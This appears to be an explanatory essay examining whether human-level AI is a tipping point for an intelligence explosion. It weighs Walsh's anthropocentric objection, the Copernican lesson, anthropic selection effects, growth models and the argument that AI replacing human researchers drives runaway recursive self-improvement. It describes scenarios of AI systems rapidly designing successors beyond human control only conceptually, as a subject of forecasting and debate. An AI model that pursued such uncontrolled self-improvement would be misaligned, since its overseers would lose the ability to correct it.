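# Is human-level intelligence a tipping point for machine self-improvement?

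## What does it mean to call human-level intelligence a tipping point?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) performs about as well as humans across intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Many writers on the future of AI expect superintelligence to arrive soon after human-level AI. Their usual reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making the next. If that process became self-sustaining and very quickly carried machine intelligence far past the human level, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

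A tipping point is a level or condition past which growth in intelligence starts to drive itself and becomes much faster. Progress in AI then depends mostly on how good the machines already are, whereas before it depended mostly on human researchers and the money and computers they had. Calling human-level intelligence a tipping point means claiming that this change begins at about the level where machines match humans. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, objected in 2016 that there is no reason to place the tipping point at that level.

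### Good's argument and Bostrom's claim

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

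The first half of Good's 1965 argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity also beats every human at designing machines. The second half is looser. The explosion needs many rounds of design, with each machine building the next, and Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves even this repetition implicit. Good also doesn't specify how much each round improves the machine or how long a round takes, so his reasoning would equally fit a long line of machines, each slightly better than the last and each taking years to build. He also starts from a machine well above human level, so his argument doesn't address whether a machine that merely equals humans would be enough.

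The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that "Human-level artificial intelligence leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence", and that machines and humans would probably be evenly matched only for a short time. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes these lines as an example of treating human intelligence as a tipping point. But Walsh's quotation omits Bostrom's reason, which is Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double about every two years. At that rate, computing power would grow 128-fold in fourteen years, so fourteen years after human-level AI there could be machines that think more than a hundred times faster than people. Better software would probably add to this.

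That calculation doesn't make human-level intelligence a tipping point, because Bostrom assumed that chips would keep getting faster at the same rate as in previous decades, both before and after machines reached that level. A few paragraphs later, Bostrom discussed machines that design their own successors, but was much less sure about them. Returns to AI research might diminish once researchers had made the easy improvements, and Bostrom saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". Bostrom did describe a tipping point in a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), in which a machine uses its greater intelligence to improve itself further, each cycle runs faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. Even there, Bostrom allowed that the transition might be gradual.

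### Four claims that people run together

"Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion" packs at least four claims into one sentence:

- Some tipping point exists.
- It lies at the human level.
- Humans can build a machine that reaches it.
- Growth beyond it is fast, in the ordinary sense of months or a few years.

Growth past a tipping point is by definition much faster than growth before it, but it can still be slow, so the claim about speed is not redundant. If an advance that would have taken a field three centuries now takes thirty years, progress has sped up tenfold, and everyone still has plenty of time to notice.

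Suppose an engineer thinks that AI will begin to drive its own progress once it can reliably write code and run experiments, long before it can do most of what humans do. She expects companies to build such a system soon, but thinks the improvement that follows will take decades because each new generation will need months of training on scarce chips. She accepts that a tipping point exists and that people can build AI that reaches it, but she doesn't think that it lies at human level or that fast growth will follow.

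Positions like hers are common in the literature, where people seldom accept or reject all the claims together. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, divides the idea of a technological singularity (an older and vaguer name for much the same event) into superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but not discontinuity. Chaisson argues that the arrival of superintelligence need not be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps towards complex systems.

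The claim that a tipping point exists is also older than the claim about where it lies. A timeline by the blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949 on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann said that automata below a certain "critical size" can only build simpler ones, but that above it the process can become explosive, with each automaton building others more complex and more capable than itself. He did not define this size by comparison with humans. The same timeline includes an earlier version of Good's argument, from 1959, in which the explosion begins once someone has designed a machine that is "good enough", which in context means good enough to design an even better machine. Good did not say how such a machine would compare with a human being.

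### Walsh's objection in outline

Walsh presented the paper in February 2016 at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, and republished it with small changes in *AI Magazine* in 2017. It gives six arguments against a runaway growth of machine intelligence. One is that speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster will still not play chess. Another is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving at it. Returns may also diminish. If a system's first redesign adds half its original intelligence, and each later redesign adds half the previous gain, its intelligence never quite doubles. Intelligence may have limits not far above the human level. Finally, some problems are out of reach of any ordinary computer, however fast.

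The remaining argument, which Walsh calls anthropocentric, is the one that concerns the human level. First, it is unclear which human level people mean. Second, the history of science, including the work of Copernicus and Darwin, should have taught humans that they are not as special as they like to believe, so there is no reason to suppose that their intelligence is a tipping point. Third, a common reply is that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence, but this assumes its conclusion because it takes for granted that humans are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process.

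Walsh did predict superhuman AI, and in 2016 put it 30 or 40 years away. Walsh also states that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but objects to choosing the human level. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply that leans the other way, Yampolskiy (2017) likewise describes Walsh as expecting machines to pass humans but doubting that runaway growth will follow. Of the four claims, Walsh leaves open whether a tipping point exists, rejects the human level as an unsupported guess about where it lies, treats the human ability to reach it as undecided, and thinks runaway growth improbable.

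Oddly, Walsh's own definition of the singularity does not mention the human level as a starting point either. It refers to a machine "of sufficient intelligence" to redesign itself and become more intelligent. The anthropocentric objection does not apply to that definition, only to the further assumption that "sufficient" means "human". Yampolskiy concedes that nobody knows the minimum. It could be about the human level or, in principle, below it. It could also be some unknown distance above, since human programmers have not managed to redesign themselves.

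The term "human level" is vague. Walsh says human intelligence is better seen as a spread than as a point. The threshold is therefore unclear unless an argument specifies whether the machine must pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Ability also varies across skills. According to the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine by that standard would look very superhuman. An alternative standard in the notes is a machine that competes with a human overall, with some talents beyond ours and some gaps. This is closer to how real systems develop but, as acknowledged in the notes, hard to define.

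Recent versions of the claim are more specific. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sets the threshold at AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research", and expects systems that match the best experts in every field to follow by 2030. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also focus on automating AI research and development, which they think may well happen before most other work is automated. On either account, a machine could set off an explosion while it was still worse than an ordinary person at many other things. Whether to call this threshold "human-level" is partly a question of wording, but it is much narrower than the one Walsh attacked.

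### How fast is fast?

The various accounts of an explosion predict different curves, but people use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows quickly. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In hyperbolic growth, which is faster still, each doubling takes less time than the last. The three functions below all start at 1; the exponential and hyperbolic ones are Walsh's examples.

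| Time *t* | Linear, 1 + *t* | Exponential, 2^*t* | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | the curve has ended |

The exponential trails the straight line at first but is far ahead by *t* = 10. It still has a finite value at every date, but the hyperbola does not. The hyperbola goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter and from 4 to 8 in an eighth, so it doubles infinitely many times before *t* = 1, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

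Ord writes the standard model behind these curves as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant and *r* sets how strongly current capability affects further growth. Growth is linear when *r* = 0, exponential when *r* = 1 and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1 (the function in the table has *r* = 2). Other equations give curves that grow faster than any exponential but have no singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. The hyperbola is supposed to fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, until growth reaches some limit.

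Walsh's first "quibble" is that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. He is right, and exponential growth is not enough for a tipping point either. Walsh notes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975, and this has not set off runaway improvement. A tipping point also requires a change in the growth rate. In one course of events that Ord finds plausible, AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. The tipping point comes next, when automation shortens each round of improvement and growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth then settles into a new, much steeper exponential at machine speed before levelling off.

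Walsh's second quibble is about measurement. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale. For example, 10, 100, 1,000 becomes 1, 2, 3. This problem arises in practice in chess, where players' strength is usually given in Elo points. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is itself logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains points at a steady rate is therefore also improving exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither description is more correct than the other.

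A hyperbolic singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a quantity grows without bound by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord concludes that switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove the singularity. Some other changes of scale can remove it. Suppose the fraction of tasks a system gets right, *t*, rises steadily from 0 to 1. The average number of tasks per failure, shown in the last column of the table, is 1/(1 − *t*), which is 10 at 90 per cent accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. It becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1, but this means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

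A statement that AI progress "is exponential" or "is speeding up" means little until someone says what they are measuring. One way around this is to measure time instead of intelligence. Chan and colleagues do this when they define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own development so much that progress that would otherwise have taken years happens within months or less. We can time the advance from one system to a better one without scoring either, as long as we agree which is better. It is harder to estimate how long human researchers would have needed to make the same advance on their own, which the definition also requires.

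## Does the history of science show that human intelligence is nothing special?

Walsh's anthropocentric argument relies on the Copernican lesson, the generalisation that science keeps showing humans to be less special than they had thought. The lesson is named after Nicolaus Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. Walsh expects AI to provide the next example after Copernicus and Charles Darwin, by showing that human intelligence is "itself nothing special". Placing the tipping point at the human level would then be anthropocentric, because it would treat humans as the centre or measure of things without independent reason. How much the lesson proves depends on which beliefs the earlier discoveries overturned.

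### Which beliefs fell, and on what evidence

Most astronomers before Copernicus followed Ptolemy, who in the second century described a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe, orbited by the Sun, Moon, planets and stars. They also thought that the Earth differed in kind from the heavens, which were made of a special substance that naturally moved in circles. Astronomers gave up both beliefs slowly. Danielson and Graney (2014), in *The Case Against Copernicus*, write that no more than a dozen serious astronomers had rejected the idea of a motionless Earth by 1600, and that the others had good reasons for keeping it.

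One objection to a moving Earth was that nobody could explain what would keep such a heavy body moving. Another was that if the Earth moved, the stars should shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax, and nobody could detect it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But stars appear to have a measurable width, and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe calculated that at such distances even the smallest would dwarf the Sun. (The width is an optical effect, which physicists explained only in the nineteenth century.) Brahe's own system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, had none of these problems. Galileo's telescope observations of Jupiter's moons and Venus's phases refuted Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's.

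Newton's physics later explained how the Earth could move. In the late 1720s James Bradley found a small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions caused by the Earth's own motion, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax. None of this evidence concerned whether humans are special. Someone in 1600 who backed Copernicus because "we are probably not special" would have been right, but unable to answer Brahe's objections.

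Astronomers later made a similar mistake about the Sun. Counts of stars in different directions seemed to put it near the middle of the Milky Way, because interstellar dust hides distant stars and leaves the observer at the centre of the visible region. Around 1918 Harlow Shapley mapped the globular clusters, dense balls of stars scattered around the galaxy, and found that they centre on a point far from the Sun, in the direction of Sagittarius. The Sun is about 26,000 light years from the galaxy's centre. The galaxy is not at the centre of the universe either, since, as Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, the expanding universe has no spatial centre.

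Darwin's work overturned a belief about origins, that humans came into being separately from other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874), he pointed out that every bone in the human skeleton has a counterpart in a monkey, a bat or a seal. Early human embryos have slits at the sides of the neck, where fish develop gills. Humans also have organs that do little or nothing for them, such as male nipples and the appendix, which Darwin took to be the remnant of a pouch of the gut that is much longer in many plant-eating mammals. Unlike separate creation, descent from earlier animals explains these leftovers.

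Genetics has since confirmed that humans and apes are related. According to *Origin and evolution of acrocentric chromosomes in human and great apes* (2025), most great ape chromosomes match their human counterparts along their whole length, and human chromosome 2 consists of two ancestral ape chromosomes joined end to end. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), Yoo, Rhie and colleagues sequenced more than 99 per cent of the genomes of six ape species, so biologists can now compare nearly all of these species' DNA with human DNA.

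The idea that these discoveries form a series owes much to Sigmund Freud. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, first published in German in 1917, Freud (1920) listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus had delivered the cosmological blow, Darwin the biological one, and psychoanalysis was delivering the psychological one. Freud attacked the belief that people know and control what goes on in their own minds, and concluded that "the Ego is not master in its own house". His evidence came from neurotic patients, who had thoughts and impulses that they could neither explain nor drive away. He interpreted their symptoms as substitutes for repressed sexual wishes.

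Psychologists today accept that much mental processing is unconscious, but this is a far weaker claim than Freud's theory. In *Copernican revolutions of the mind*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2021) says that Freud's model lacks the clarity, predictive power and evidence of Copernicus's and Darwin's theories. Freud wrote his essay to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis, and he attributed their resistance to wounded pride, an explanation more flattering to his theory than weak evidence.

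### Was the centre a place of honour?

Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, argues that most authorities before Copernicus considered the centre of the universe a lowly place, whereas Freud wrote that people had taken the Earth's central position as a sign of its dominance. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall to the centre, the Earth is there because it consists of the heaviest and coarsest element, and things get better farther up. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that the parts of the universe nearest the centre are the darkest and most inert, and warned readers not to think that the heavenly spheres existed for their sake. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen in ice at the exact centre. The Renaissance humanist Pico della Mirandola, in what is now called the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, described the Earth as "the excrementary and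 filthy parts of the lower world".

Many early Copernicans thought that moving the Earth out of the centre raised its status. Galileo wrote that the Earth was not the sump where the universe's filth collects, and that he wanted to place it in heaven. Kepler thought that people could study the universe properly only from a moving viewpoint, and that the Earth's orbit, with planets both inside and outside it, was the best one available. In 1640 John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, was still answering opponents who argued that the Earth must be at the centre because it is vile and the centre is the worst place. Danielson finds the familiar story that Copernicus humbled humanity only from about the 1650s. The French writer Fontenelle popularised it by praising Copernicus for humbling human vanity, and Goethe later repeated it.

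Mano Singham brought this correction to a wider audience of physicists in *The Copernican myths*, in *Physics Today* (2007). Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, complained that Singham had left out facts that support the popular account. Danielson also mentions one major medieval thinker, Saadia Gaon, who did connect the central Earth with human importance, and admits that he has no definitive explanation of how the cliché arose. People can also live in a lowly place and still believe that the universe is about them, which supports Danielson's main point that where humans are and how much they matter were separate questions. Copernicus himself moved the Earth from the center but still wrote that God had made the universe for our sake.

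So Copernicus is a weaker example for the lesson than people usually suppose. His theory refuted the belief that the Earth is motionless, central and unlike the planets, but people had not generally believed that the centre was the best place to be.

### Carter's reply to the Copernican principle

Cosmologists turned the lesson into a working assumption, the Copernican principle. In Klowden and Tao's version, the Earth is one planet among countless others, with no special status under the laws of nature. Danielson avoids the term because people define it in so many ways, but does not object to the bare claim that the universe has no unique centre.

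A much stronger version of the Copernican principle holds that our situation is typical in every respect. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold used it to develop the steady state theory, in which the universe looks much the same from every place and at every time. The theory was wrong. One piece of evidence against it came in the mid-1960s, when astronomers discovered a faint glow of microwaves left over from a hot, dense early period quite unlike the present. Our place in time is unusual, and anyone who relied on the principle here would have reached a false conclusion.

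The physicist Brandon Carter, in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), accepted that we must not assume without reason that we are at the centre, but rejected the "most questionable dogma" that our situation cannot be privileged in any way. Observers need temperatures and chemical conditions that most places and times do not offer, so they will always find themselves somewhere unusual. Most of the universe is almost empty space, for instance, but nobody should be surprised to be living on a planet. Carter called this the anthropic principle, but later regretted the name because the point applies to any observers, human or not.

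In his *Editorial note* to a reprint of Carter's paper, Ellis (2011) calls the anthropic principle one of the most controversial proposals in cosmology. Carter distinguished a weak version, about where and when observers find themselves, from a strong version, about what the universe as a whole must be like. He was much less willing to defend the strong version. Only the weak version matters for this argument. It describes an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist.

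Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explained how the bias works with an example about a barn. Wheat is disappearing, and the culprits may be mice (theory A) or rats (theory B). The investigator sets a trap and catches a mouse, which is the evidence E. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

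If the trap can hold either animal, a mouse is much more likely under theory A, so the first factor on the right is large and the odds shift towards mice. But if the trap is too small for rats, the first catch will be a mouse under either theory, provided there are a few mice about, so the factor is close to 1 and the investigator learns almost nothing. Similarly, we cannot infer that life is common from finding it on Earth, the first habitable planet we examined, because we could not have started on a lifeless one.

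Selection effects can also explain an apparent coincidence. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in natural units, roughly matches a simple power of the strength of gravity. If gravity's strength is constant, the match holds only during one period, and it seemed too lucky that we live in that period. Dirac therefore proposed that gravity weakens over time so that the match always holds. Robert Dicke found a simpler explanation in 1961. Living things need elements made by stars that have already burned out, and they need other stars that are still shining to keep them warm. So observers like us exist only when the universe is about as old as a typical star gets, and the strength of gravity determines how long stars last.

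Carter's point is especially relevant to intelligence, because only a species clever enough for science can ask whether its intelligence is a tipping point. Humans therefore aren't a random draw from the Earth's species. An astronomer, by contrast, doesn't need to be at the centre of the galaxy to do astronomy, so it's reasonable to expect a typical location. The Copernican principle is least reliable for the traits that observers need in order to ask the question. However, a species can be clever enough to ask where the tipping point is without being at it.

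### Is the list picked from the failures?

If someone counts only the beliefs about human specialness that turned out to be false, the record will look terrible whether or not humans are special. A fair count would also include the beliefs that survived and the times people expected humans to be ordinary and were wrong.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sets out the standard case that human intelligence is still distinctive. A bat's echolocation and a migratory bird's sense of direction serve particular purposes, while humans use their intelligence in almost every domain. Humans also pass on knowledge that accumulates over generations, and they change their environments to suit themselves, whereas other species have to adapt to theirs. Researchers have found simpler forms of several supposedly human abilities in other animals, but no other species has developed writing, mathematics or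 computers. The paper goes on to question how valuable general intelligence is.

Steady state cosmology and, as far as anyone knows, the idea that the other planets have inhabitants like ours are both failed predictions that our situation would prove typical. Kepler believed there were people on Jupiter. Danielson recounts that Kepler felt rather sorry for them and thought God had given them four moons as a consolation. Earth is still the only place where we know life exists.

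Authors also tend to end the series with their own subject. Freud ended it with psychoanalysis and Walsh with AI. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* that argues that it does, puts Alan Turing after Copernicus and Darwin (the philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted the passage). Togelius, as discussed below, ends with a nearly opposite claim about general intelligence. These authors may be right, but their final entries are the claims they are arguing for, so those entries cannot count as further evidence for the pattern.

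Scientific discoveries have undermined beliefs that humans have a special location in the universe or a separate origin, but beliefs that humans can do things no other animal can do have held up rather well. The claim that human-level intelligence is a tipping point is closer to the second kind of belief, because it concerns what a certain level of ability makes possible.

### Walsh's inference, step by step

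Walsh's reasoning can be written out as follows:

1. Science has repeatedly shown humans to be less special than they believed.
2. So human intelligence is probably nothing special either.
3. If human intelligence is nothing special, there is no reason to suppose that it is a tipping point.
4. So there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is a tipping point.

Statement 1 is true of humans' location and origin. Statement 2 extends it to ability, where the record is different, so the support is weak. Statement 3 has a more serious problem, because "special" no longer means the same thing. The discoveries in statement 1 showed that humans have an ordinary place and ancestry. Whether human-level intelligence is a tipping point depends on what happens once something reaches that level, and something ordinary in place and ancestry can still have an extraordinary effect.

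Cyanobacteria, for example, evolved from other bacteria in the usual way and lived in unremarkable water, but they produced oxygen, which began to transform the atmosphere over two billion years ago. A smooth scale can also have thresholds. A lump of uranium-235 just above the critical mass differs from one just below it only in degree, but only the larger one sustains a chain reaction. Darwin held that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind, and Walsh likewise puts humans on a spectrum with mice and cockroaches, but intelligence could still have a threshold like this. Whether it does depends on how intelligence works, which Copernicus and Darwin didn't study.

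History is also the wrong kind of evidence for statement 4, which is that no good reason exists. The only way to check that is to examine the reasons people give. In reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy writes that some experts consider the human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis, a principle from the theory of computation, and not out of bias. The thesis implies that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, could calculate exactly what a simple universal computer could. On this view, humans already have the most general kind of computing ability there is.

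This reply rightly offers an independent reason, but the reason is a poor one. Ordinary computers have had the same universality for decades, apart from their limited memory, without starting an intelligence explosion. If universality were the tipping point, machines would have passed it long before they could hold a conversation. Yampolskiy's claim therefore fails, although the charge of anthropocentrism against it fails too.

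### Why would the tipping point fall in our narrow band?

A better version of Walsh's argument doesn't need the history of science. On a scale of intelligence that runs from cockroaches through mice and humans to machines far beyond us, humans occupy only a small stretch. If there is a tipping point somewhere on the scale, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to fall within that stretch.

Some invented numbers show how strong this is. Let the scale run from 0 to 100, with all humans between 20 and 22. If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere, it has a 2 per cent chance of falling in the human band. Walsh narrows the range in his book *2062*, from which Scroll.in published an excerpt. He thinks that the tipping point is probably not below the human level, because people could then simulate a machine at that lower level and use it to start the process already. This rules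 out everything below 20 and raises the chance to 2 in 80, or 2.5 per cent. (The argument is a bit quick, since there may be sub-human minds that nobody yet knows how to simulate.)

The result depends heavily on where the scale ends. If intelligence cannot go beyond 30, the tipping point has to be between 20 and 30, and the chance that it falls in the human band is 20 per cent. Walsh thinks it possible that there is a limit not far above us. Such a limit would count against an explosion, but it would also make a tipping point at the human level less surprising, so one of his arguments weakens the other. The result also depends on the units, because a different scale could make the human band look wider or narrower. Still, if nobody can say why the tipping point should be at the human level, it's reasonable to think that it probably isn't.

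A match with human scale is not suspicious if someone can explain it. Doorways could be any height from a millimetre to a kilometre, but they are usually a little taller than people. This is neither a coincidence nor a sign of anthropocentrism, because people make doorways to walk through. Dicke dealt with Dirac's coincidence in the same way, by showing that the two quantities were connected.

Believers in a tipping point usually argue that because humans currently design AI, a machine that matches them can take over the work. If that mechanism is sound, the threshold is near the human level because humans set the standard that the machine has to meet. The coincidence argument doesn't address whether the mechanism is sound. Suppose, with the same made-up scale, that you give the mechanism a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that if it is right the tipping point is certainly in the human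 band. If it is wrong, you fall back on 2.5 per cent. Your overall probability is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 51 per cent. If you give the mechanism only a 10 per cent chance, the answer is about 12 per cent. In both cases, nearly all of the final figure comes from the probability you give the mechanism.

### Both sides accuse each other of anthropocentrism

The Copernican lesson counts equally against the view that AI will reach the human level and then stop. If humans are nothing special, an upper limit on intelligence within the narrow human range would be as much of a coincidence as a tipping point there. Walsh accepts this, and writes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to the limit.

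A mechanism could support the claim that machines face a limit near the human level, just as one could support the claim of a tipping point there. Klowden and Tao point out that current models depend heavily on data that humans produce, and someone might argue from this that it will be hard for machines to far surpass humans. That argument may or may not be right, but it isn't anthropocentric, because it gives a reason for the limit.

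Klowden and Tao use the lesson against a different group, those who insist that machines will never have real understanding or creativity, however well they perform. They call this view "human-chauvinistic" and compare it to belief in a "god of the gaps", whose role shrinks with every new scientific explanation. They liken human intelligence to the Earth after Copernicus, one planet among others, with no need to argue about which deserves to be the centre. Belkin similarly told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism. Walsh accuses people who expect an intelligence explosion once machines equal humans of treating human intelligence as special too.

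Togelius turns the accusation on believers in an explosion more radically. He argues that the belief due to be overthrown is that humans have general intelligence at all. No individual can do more than a tiny fraction of what humanity can do, and most people cannot even explain how a zip or a toilet works. Unaided humans are also hopeless at some tasks, such as searching a large database or factorising large numbers. Togelius rejects the reply that a person could in principle do anything a computer does by working through its instructions with pen and paper. He says the calculation would then be the work of a human plus a lot of filing cabinets, and the human would die before finishing most of it. This is also a good answer to Yampolskiy's appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, because that thesis concerns an idealised person who never runs out of time or paper.

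Togelius concludes that arguments for an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as fungible, as if a system good at some intellectual tasks would be good at all the others, including building a better system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that denying general intelligence even to humans is a coherent position, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Johnson reports that they also use a less demanding definition of general intelligence, which requires broad competence with reasonable depth but not mastery of every task. Humans clearly have general intelligence in that sense, and Togelius's examples don't show otherwise.

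But changing the definition doesn't remove the worry about fungibility. It is a problem for anyone who argues that a machine must be good at improving AI because it has good all-round abilities. It is less of a problem for Patel's version, which starts from machines that already match the best humans at AI research, so Patel doesn't need to infer that skill from any other.

Togelius's view is also a problem for Walsh. He notes that ethologists, who study animal behaviour, see little use in comparing the cognitive abilities of different species, because each species' abilities suit its way of life. If they are right, there is no single scale with cockroaches near the bottom and humans further up, and so no narrow human band that the tipping point could lie inside or outside. A tipping point would instead depend on whether a machine has the particular abilities needed to improve AI.

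## Why would matching human designers set off rapid improvement?

People design today's AI systems, so AI advances only as fast as those people can work. Good researchers are scarce, take more than twenty years to raise and educate, and can't be copied. Suppose a company builds a machine that does AI research as well as its staff. The company can run as many copies as its computers allow. If those copies design a better machine, the company can run copies of that one instead and have them work on the next design. This loop is the main reason for placing the tipping point at the human level.

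A machine that exactly equals one researcher adds only as much as hiring one more researcher, which companies do all the time without setting off rapid improvement. But a machine has advantages over a human colleague. Yampolskiy notes that it can work without breaks or sleep, that people can duplicate it, and that its code is much quicker to edit than DNA. The machine doesn't have to modify itself, either. Ord counts an AI that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement, as well as one that rewrites its own files.

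The effect is easiest to see with speed alone. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a 1996 version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. As long as the designers are human, speed doubles every two years. Once they are programs running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

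Each doubling takes the same amount of work, and only who does the work changes. Bostrom's 2000 forecast did not include this change. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity. Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article obsolete.

### Which humans, and at what work?

On this account, the threshold depends on who does the designing. If a species twice as clever as humans did the world's AI research, a machine would have to match that species to replace it, and a human-level machine might only be a junior assistant. The threshold also rises as human researchers get better tools, because a machine then has to do more to equal them.

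This argument helps answer Walsh's complaint that nobody specifies which human level they mean. The level that matters is the AI research ability of the people who build the best AI systems. A machine that equalled an average adult at everything could not replace an AI researcher, because the average adult can't do that job.

AI research consists of many tasks, and machines are unlikely to match people at all of them at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI as taking over a larger share of research tasks as it becomes more capable. The tasks left to people can limit how fast research goes. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows a point about algorithms from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can go as fast as you like but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole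 process can become at most ten times faster. Likewise, if people still do research work that used to take up 1 per cent of the time, and other tasks have to wait for it, research can become at most a hundred times faster.

Human labour limits the speed of progress until machines can do every task. This is a separate reason to think fully matching human designers is special, though a tenfold speed-up would already be dramatic. Other limits would remain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research as needing both thinking and computing power. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of computing power, even unlimited machine researchers would have to wait for their experiments.

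### Turing's atomic pile

The idea of a threshold for minds is older than Good's argument. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) responded to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

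Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

A small difference between minds could matter a great deal because ideas lead to further ideas. If each idea leads on average to *k* others, and *k* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 ideas when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit.

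Turing's threshold falls within the human range, with most people below it and a few above. But it concerns how ideas multiply within a mind, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily make a mind better at producing them. The people he considered supercritical produced theories but did not become superintelligent. In an intelligence explosion, the ideas would also have to improve the mind that produces them. Turing didn't claim much for the comparison, which he called one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

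### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the point where a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions, rather than from people's work on it, the "crossover". According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he expects machines to reach the crossover some time after they pass the human level.

Machines could begin doing most of the research before or after any one machine equals a human researcher, because their share of the work depends on how many there are as well as how good they are. In a field with 1,000 human researchers, one machine as good as a researcher would do about a thousandth of the work. If the work divides neatly, such machines would do most of it once there were more than 1,000 copies. If each machine could do the whole job but only at half the speed, it would take more than 2,000 copies.

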